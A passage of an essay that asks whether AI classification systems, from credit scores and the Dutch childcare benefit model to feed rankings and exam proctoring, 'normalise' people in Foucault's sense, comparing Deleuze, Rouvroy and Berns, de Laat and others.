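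The Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, with exceptions for some police work. Written posts aren't biometric data, so the ban does not stop a program from inferring political opinions from what somebody writes. The ban also omits nationality and region of origin, which DIAS is meant to help officials check. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

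Credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the assessment of asylum claims are legal but "high-risk". Suppliers of such systems were originally required to document them, test their data and allow for human oversight from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these duties, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses. The proposal kept the bans on social scoring and biometric categorisation, but the delayed duties matter more to the people being classified because most classifiers are not banned.

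### Would public or open models help?

Public ownership seems the obvious remedy if private ownership is the problem. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They published the model along with its training data and methods. A researcher who suspects that Apertus rates a dialect unfavourably can look for the cause in the data, which is impossible with most commercial models.

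Public money met several of the critics' demands in this case by providing access and ensuring that no shareholder profits from collecting more data. But most of the value comes from the openness, which public ownership doesn't guarantee. Public bodies also owned Robodebt, the Dutch risk model and China's laboratory for minority-language models. A ministry with its own language model would no longer depend on a company, but it would also no longer have a supplier that might refuse its requests.

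Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, though developers often keep the training data secret. A hospital or charity can run the model on its own computers, test it for bias and retrain it. Its downloaded copy also stays the same if the supplier withdraws or changes the model.

A secret police force has the same freedom. Developers can attach conditions to an open-weight model, but they have even less chance of enforcing them than Anthropic had with the Pentagon, because they may not know who is using it. An agency could remove the model's trained refusals and use it for mass surveillance without negotiating with anyone. Openness weakens companies' control over categories, and so also removes one of the few obstacles a company can put in a government's way.

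Access to a finished model also comes only after somebody has chosen what it should treat as a good answer. Some developers have tried asking the public earlier. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model, then trained an experimental model to follow the result. Roughly half the ideas matched those in Anthropic's own list of principles. The participants influenced the norm, but Anthropic decided whether to hold the vote and what to do with the result.

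Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further by keeping control of the data. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record themselves reading sentences. In ten days, about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech, enough to train a speech recogniser that was 86 per cent accurate. Te Hiku holds the recordings as a guardian for the community. It turned down a company that wanted to buy Māori speech data, and its licence requires any use of the data to benefit Māori.

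This comes closer to "community access and community consent" than any of the public or commercial systems. It worked for a fairly small language community with a trusted broadcaster and a single, well-defined task. A credit bureau's customers have no comparable organisation to act for them, and many don't know the bureau has a file on them until a bank turns them down.

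## Is this normalisation, or a different kind of power?

A credit score might not normalise anyone in Foucault's sense, no matter who calculates it. Some of Foucault's successors in France and Belgium argue that computers introduced a different kind of power, which needs no common norm. If they are right, claim A is wrong, because AI would be replacing the power of the older institutions instead of continuing it.

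### Moulds and modulation

In the societies Foucault described, people pass from one enclosed space to another: the family, the school, the barracks, the factory, and sometimes the hospital or prison. Each has its own rules, and a new arrival starts from scratch. In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), Deleuze argued that all these enclosures were breaking down and that "societies of control" were replacing them. He compared discipline to a mould that presses everyone into one fixed shape, and control to a mould that keeps changing shape, which he called "modulation".

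One of Deleuze's examples was pay. A factory treated its workers as a single body, which made them easier for the boss to watch but also easier for a union to organise. A modern corporation keeps adjusting each person's salary through challenges and contests, so colleagues compete with one another. Deleuze thought schools were changing in a similar way, with continuous assessment replacing the examination and training becoming perpetual, unlike the rifle drill that a recruit eventually finishes.

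Control also identifies people differently. A disciplinary institution knew each person by a signature and by a number that gave their place in the mass. A control society uses a code as a password, which either lets someone through or doesn't. Individuals become "dividuals", whom organisations can divide into separate pieces of data. Deleuze borrowed an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents need an electronic card to leave their flat, street or neighbourhood. The card might fail on a particular day or between certain hours. Nobody has to train the cardholder to behave, because a computer opens the barrier or keeps it shut.

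Deleuze's essay is only about 2,400 words long, and *Control Societies*, a scholarly introduction to the subject, notes that its brevity leaves the historical basis of the argument obscure. Electronic tagging has spread since 1990, as the essay suggested it would, but the enclosures have not disappeared. The number of people in American prisons and jails roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008. Merit pay doesn't eliminate norms either, since a manager who awards bonuses has to rank the staff by some measure.

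### Profiles without an average man

The Belgian scholars Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation*, argue that data mining needs no shared norm. They describe three stages. Companies and governments first collect as much data as they can, often before they know how they will use it. Software then looks for correlations without anyone proposing a hypothesis. Finally, organisations use the resulting profiles to predict what people will do and to act in advance, often by changing people's surroundings instead of giving them orders.

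Quetelet compared every soldier with one average man. A data-mining profile instead links a person to many shifting relations between measurements, and with enough of these it can fit even someone very unusual. Rouvroy and Berns describe this as a way of seeing society without any relation to "the average" or "the norm". On their account, an organisation that uses such profiles tries to avoid being surprised by anyone, and no longer tries to exclude people who are far from the average.

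Rouvroy and Berns give the example of a traveller who finds a flight from Brussels to Pisa for €180. She checks other websites, finds nothing cheaper and returns half an hour later, when the price is €230. The airline's software has classed her as a captive customer who is likely to buy quickly before the price rises again. If she switches to another computer, the price is €180. Rouvroy and Berns don't name the airline or report any measurements, so this is only an illustration. But it shows what they mean, because the airline acts on a profile without telling the traveller that she did anything wrong or wanting her to become a better traveller.

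She also has no rule to disobey, because customers don't experience a profile as something they could break, as they could a public law, and be punished for breaking. Rouvroy and Berns add that organisations screening for fraud or terrorism don't regard false positives as failures, because they want to catch every real case. In their view, errors cannot throw such a system into crisis, since each one becomes data for improving the profiles.

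Rouvroy repeated the main claim in the title of a later article, *Governing Without Norms* (2018), but the 2013 article is less absolute. In it, Rouvroy and Berns accept that software depends on its designers' intentions, and they describe the last stage as applying "the norm" to individual behaviour. They also say changing people's surroundings can make some kinds of marginal behaviour less and less likely. Behaviour is only marginal in relation to something more central, so their account still seems to include a norm, though nobody has to state it.

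### Who supplies the target?

According to *The disciplinary power of predictive algorithms* (de Laat, 2019), an institution supplies the norm in most predictive systems before training begins. A bank has to define a good credit risk, for example, and airport security wants to know whether a passenger intends to blow up the plane. The software then searches for the line that best separates people who conform to the norm from people who don't. People the software places on the wrong side get closer attention, such as questioning at the airport or a loan on worse terms, and are sometimes refused immediately.

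De Laat also rejects the idea that the individual has disappeared. The people whose records train a model do disappear into the data, but a bank that scores a new applicant still grants or refuses that particular person a loan. The exceptions are marketing and official campaigns that encourage people to stop smoking or claim a rent subsidy, because nobody has to comply with them. The flight to Pisa falls under these exceptions, so Rouvroy and Berns's account could hold for airlines but not for tax offices.

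*Perspectives on algorithmic normativities* (Grosman and Reigeluth, 2019) gives an unusually literal example of people supplying a norm. Grosman and Reigeluth followed a European project to detect threatening behaviour around a Swedish nuclear power plant and a nuclear waste store. The engineers wrote scenarios, such as a jogger near the plant or a boat approaching quickly, and acted them out in a field full of cables and sensors, twice, for about a week each time. Back in the laboratory, they labelled the recordings frame by frame, and the software learned from these to recognise threats.

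De Laat limits this reply to supervised learning, and it works less well for anomaly detection, where nobody supplies a target. De Laat also concedes an important difference from the discipline that Foucault described. A soldier who fails a shooting exercise knows what to practise, but a rejected borrower may not know what to change. People can only guess which behaviour looks suspicious, so they might avoid paying cash for a one-way ticket or ordering a lot of fertiliser online. De Laat concludes that this forces people's lives into conformity, but offers no measurements. People will also guess differently, and two travellers don't become more alike if one stops paying in cash and the other leaves a scarf at home.

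*Opening Black Boxes is Not Enough* (Matzner, 2017, *Foucault Studies*) finds both kinds of power in the same systems. Security agencies take their norm from data and keep updating it, much as the smallpox statisticians did. They use it to separate suspects from everybody else, as a disciplinary institution would. At an airport, some travellers volunteer information to qualify for a faster queue, which is close to what Deleuze calls control, while officials detain others or refuse them entry. American police have used software that searches arrest reports, property records and social media to score how dangerous a person at the address of an emergency call might be. The score can affect whether officers prepare to use their guns or send for a negotiator.

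In a closed school, teachers corrected the same pupils they observed. Matzner points out that data now come from nearly everyone, but only a few people face the consequences. For example, data from passengers who are never stopped still help to define what a normal passenger looks like.

Marzo (2025), in *La devianza come errore di sistema* ("Deviance as a system error"), argues that organisations increasingly treat deviance as a variable they expect, calculate and use to refine their software, and that they have no need to eliminate it. People with bad scores learn to see the scores as a personal problem they must adapt to, which makes it harder to protest against the classification itself.

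One of Marzo's own examples fits poorly with the idea that deviations refine a system. A father photographed his small son's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police found no crime, but Google refused to restore the father's account, as the New York Times reported in 2022. A company that doesn't accept that it made a mistake won't correct its software in response. Deviations can refine a system only if somebody recognises and records them correctly.

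### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts lead to different expectations about what happens to people. In the table, "modulation" is Deleuze's account, "profiles without a norm" is Rouvroy and Berns's, and "predictive discipline" is de Laat's.

| | Discipline | Modulation | Profiles without a norm | Predictive discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one standard for all? | Yes | No, it keeps changing | No, only profiles | Yes, the institution's |
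| Does the person know it? | Yes | Often only when access fails | No | They know the rule but not the warning signs |
| What happens to those who deviate? | Correction or exclusion | Their access or pay changes | Their surroundings change | Closer checks and sanctions |
| Does behaviour move towards the standard? | Yes | It keeps adjusting | It becomes more predictable | Towards what people imagine the standard to be |

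The last row is easy to misread because people can change their behaviour without becoming more alike. Suppose three call-centre workers average 4, 6 and 8 minutes per call. Their manager sets a standard of 5 minutes for everyone, and the averages become 5, 5 and 6. The gap between the fastest and the slowest shrinks from 4 minutes to 1. If software instead gives each worker a personal target 10 per cent below their old average, and all three meet it, they take 3.6, 5.4 and 7.2 minutes. Everybody works faster, but the gap is still 3.6 minutes. The shared standard is discipline, and the personal targets are closer to modulation.

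The Dutch childcare benefit score fits de Laat's account best. The system compared, ranked and excluded people without giving them a usable way to conform. Parents knew they had to submit a correct application, but they couldn't know that lacking Dutch citizenship raised their score. When officials found a mistake, they demanded the whole benefit back. A pupil at the École Militaire could work towards an epaulette, but a parent could do little about a secret score that depended partly on nationality. Some families may have stopped claiming, but that would not have made them more like a model claimant.

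The Dutch scandal also counts against Rouvroy and Berns's view that errors cannot throw such a system into crisis. Tens of thousands of false accusations helped to bring down a government, rather than simply becoming training data.

A personalised feed suits Rouvroy and Berns much better, at least for the person watching it. A viewer who likes chess and another who likes baking see different posts, and neither has failed at anything. When Twitter published part of its ranking software in 2023, the score for each post had roughly this form:

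*score* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each *p* is the predicted chance that this viewer will respond in a certain way, such as by liking or replying to the post, and each *w* is the weight of that response. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like. The chances differed from viewer to viewer, but the weights in the published version were the same for everyone. The weights therefore set a common standard for people who wrote posts but not for the people who viewed them.

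People who depend on an audience try to work out what that standard is. Marzo quotes the media scholar Taina Bucher, who calls the pressure on them a "threat of invisibility". In 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments and reshares. According to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, one Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted its posts from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. That is only one team's estimate, but it describes people moving towards a standard that Facebook had set through its choice of weights and that they had to infer from their results.

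Viewers may also become more alike. In a 2018 simulation by Allison Chaney and colleagues, programs that kept learning from choices they had already influenced made users' behaviour more uniform without serving them better. Real viewers also hear about things from friends, newspapers and shops, which could weaken the effect.

Nobody ranks people who use writing suggestions, and rejecting a suggestion takes only a little typing. Yet in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, suggestions made people's texts more alike and moved Indian writing towards American writing more than the reverse. Homogenising is the only one of Foucault's five operations that is clearly present. None of the accounts in the table predicts that people will converge on a common standard that nobody enforces.

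Foucault's idea of "pastoral power" may fit better than normalisation. It means governing people through care, as a priest guides a congregation. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026) uses the term in discussing how developers train language models, but a tool that offers to improve someone's email also presents its guidance as help. *Digital Governmentality* (2025) similarly argues that systems like ChatGPT quietly shape what users do and what they regard as relevant. However, pastoral power is hard to test, because the people it governs supposedly experience it as care and can't recognise it as power. A satisfied user would then count as evidence for the theory, even though the user may simply have received good help.

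### What does a shared ancestry show?

Pasquinelli and Joler connect AI with state registers and nineteenth-century statistics. Marzo's history runs from the confinement of beggars and the mad, through discipline and what Foucault called security, to today's algorithms. A critic could accept every step of these histories and still reject the conclusion, because the same mathematics can be used for different purposes, with different effects. Galton and Pearson developed modern correlation while promoting eugenics, but a meteorologist can use it to study how air pressure relates to rainfall.

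The historical link may also be less direct than it looks. Matzner calls it "a rather small step" from nineteenth-century files on delinquents to software that looks for criminals before they act. De Laat thinks several difficult steps lie between them. The court psychiatrists in Foucault's *Abnormal* assumed that a single accused person was guilty and searched that person's past for causes. A program has to pick out the guilty from many people, so it also needs verified records of innocent people, and it will use any correlation that helps, causal or not. The smallpox statisticians' work was closer to this, but they calculated rates for groups, whereas a program scores each person.

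De Laat is right about the technique, but this doesn't settle what the software does to people, because a method's age doesn't determine what it is used for. Critics would do better to stop treating historical origins as proof and look for what older institutions have passed on. In the Netherlands, for example, a category from official records became a feature in the risk model.

Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of such an inheritance. They estimate that removing race from the American kidney equation moved millions of adults to a different stage of disease, so the old category was clearly still affecting patients. If a modern system has inherited no records, labels or thresholds from an earlier institution, history can suggest what to look for but cannot show what the system does.

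### A concept that fits everything

Any classification compares cases with something, so anyone looking for normalisation can find it almost anywhere. *AI Literacy* (2026) states that all knowledge systems are selective and that "selectivity is always a form of power". By that standard, a bus timetable is a form of power because it lists only some stops. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why some selections ruin families while others are useful.

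*Authoritarian Recursions* (2025) compares exam-monitoring software, military targeting and social media feeds in one table, and finds delegated judgement, secrecy and self-reinforcement in all three. The similarities are real, but a student accused of cheating, a person in danger from a drone and someone who keeps seeing the same kind of video have very different problems. A word that covers all of them can't account for those differences.

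Foucault's terms stretch easily to cover the training that makes language models behave acceptably. In March 2026, *Alignment Backfire* classed this training as "security", which manages a range of acceptable variation, and explicitly not as discipline, while *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* classed it as pastoral power. It could just as easily be called discipline, since it also resembles the rifle drill. Choosing one label explains little when all three fit the same procedure. The everyday meaning of "normalisation" adds to the confusion, and *Living above the algorithm* (2026) has to distinguish the "Normalisation of AI", in which AI becomes routine, from "Normalisation using AI".

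Critics can answer this objection with a definition that rules some systems out: a system normalises people only if it places them on a common standard, penalises those who fall short, and gives them a reason and a way to move closer to it. A phone that unlocks for its owner doesn't qualify. Nor does Germany's dialect test, because nobody wants applicants to change how they speak. The phone-based lender ranks its customers, but it can profit from them at any rank and doesn't tell them how to improve. Writing suggestions don't qualify either, because they make people's texts more alike without penalising anyone. The feed does qualify for people who need an audience, because they lose readers if they ignore what it rewards.

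This definition excludes some of the critics' best-known examples. The Dutch score is instead a case of secret suspicion and punishment, which may be worse for the people involved than normalisation. An employer who ranks applicants by how standard their English is would still be normalising them if they knew about the ranking and could adapt. Researchers therefore have to find out what people know and do before they can say whether a system normalises them.

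### What bias and privacy leave out

In most technical work, "bias" means that a system makes more mistakes, or worse ones, for some groups. "Privacy" concerns who collects information about people and what they may do with it. These concepts are often enough. The manufacturer of the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could reduce its bias against Black patients without using Foucault's ideas. The concept of normalisation is more useful for predicting how people will behave once they know, or suspect, how someone is measuring them.

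Suppose a university uses exam software that watches students through their webcams and flags those who often look away from the screen. It makes equally few errors for every group, the students have agreed to it, and the university deletes the recordings the same day. The usual complaints about bias and privacy would be weak. But if the software normalises students, honest ones who used to stare at the ceiling while thinking will stop, even if it has never flagged them. The change should be greatest among students who know what the software looks for. If the university began to flag long pauses in typing instead, we would expect students to look around more freely and type more steadily.

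Exam-monitoring software might make students sit very still even if it is useless at catching cheats, because students may not know that. In a 2021 test at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, the program Proctorio flagged none of the six students whom researchers had asked to cheat.

Writing suggestions also show why it matters to look beyond bias. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, even the American texts became more alike, though the model's suggestions suited American writers better. A researcher looking only for harm to a disadvantaged group would have had little reason to check them. Privacy rules would not have prevented the change, since a model running entirely on the writer's own computer could make the same suggestions. This homogenising falls short of full normalisation because the writers faced no penalty, but Foucault's list gives researchers a reason to look for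 it.

Matzner makes a moral point that does not depend on any of these predictions about how people will change their behaviour. Even if a program for identifying suspects were perfectly transparent and unbiased, it would still be an open question whether the police should treat people as suspects because of patterns in their lives.

The exam prediction would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could tell a random half of the students that the software counts glances away from the screen, tell the other half only that it is running, and compare how often students in each half look away and how much that number varies between them. If knowing the standard affected neither, the software would be monitoring students without normalising them.
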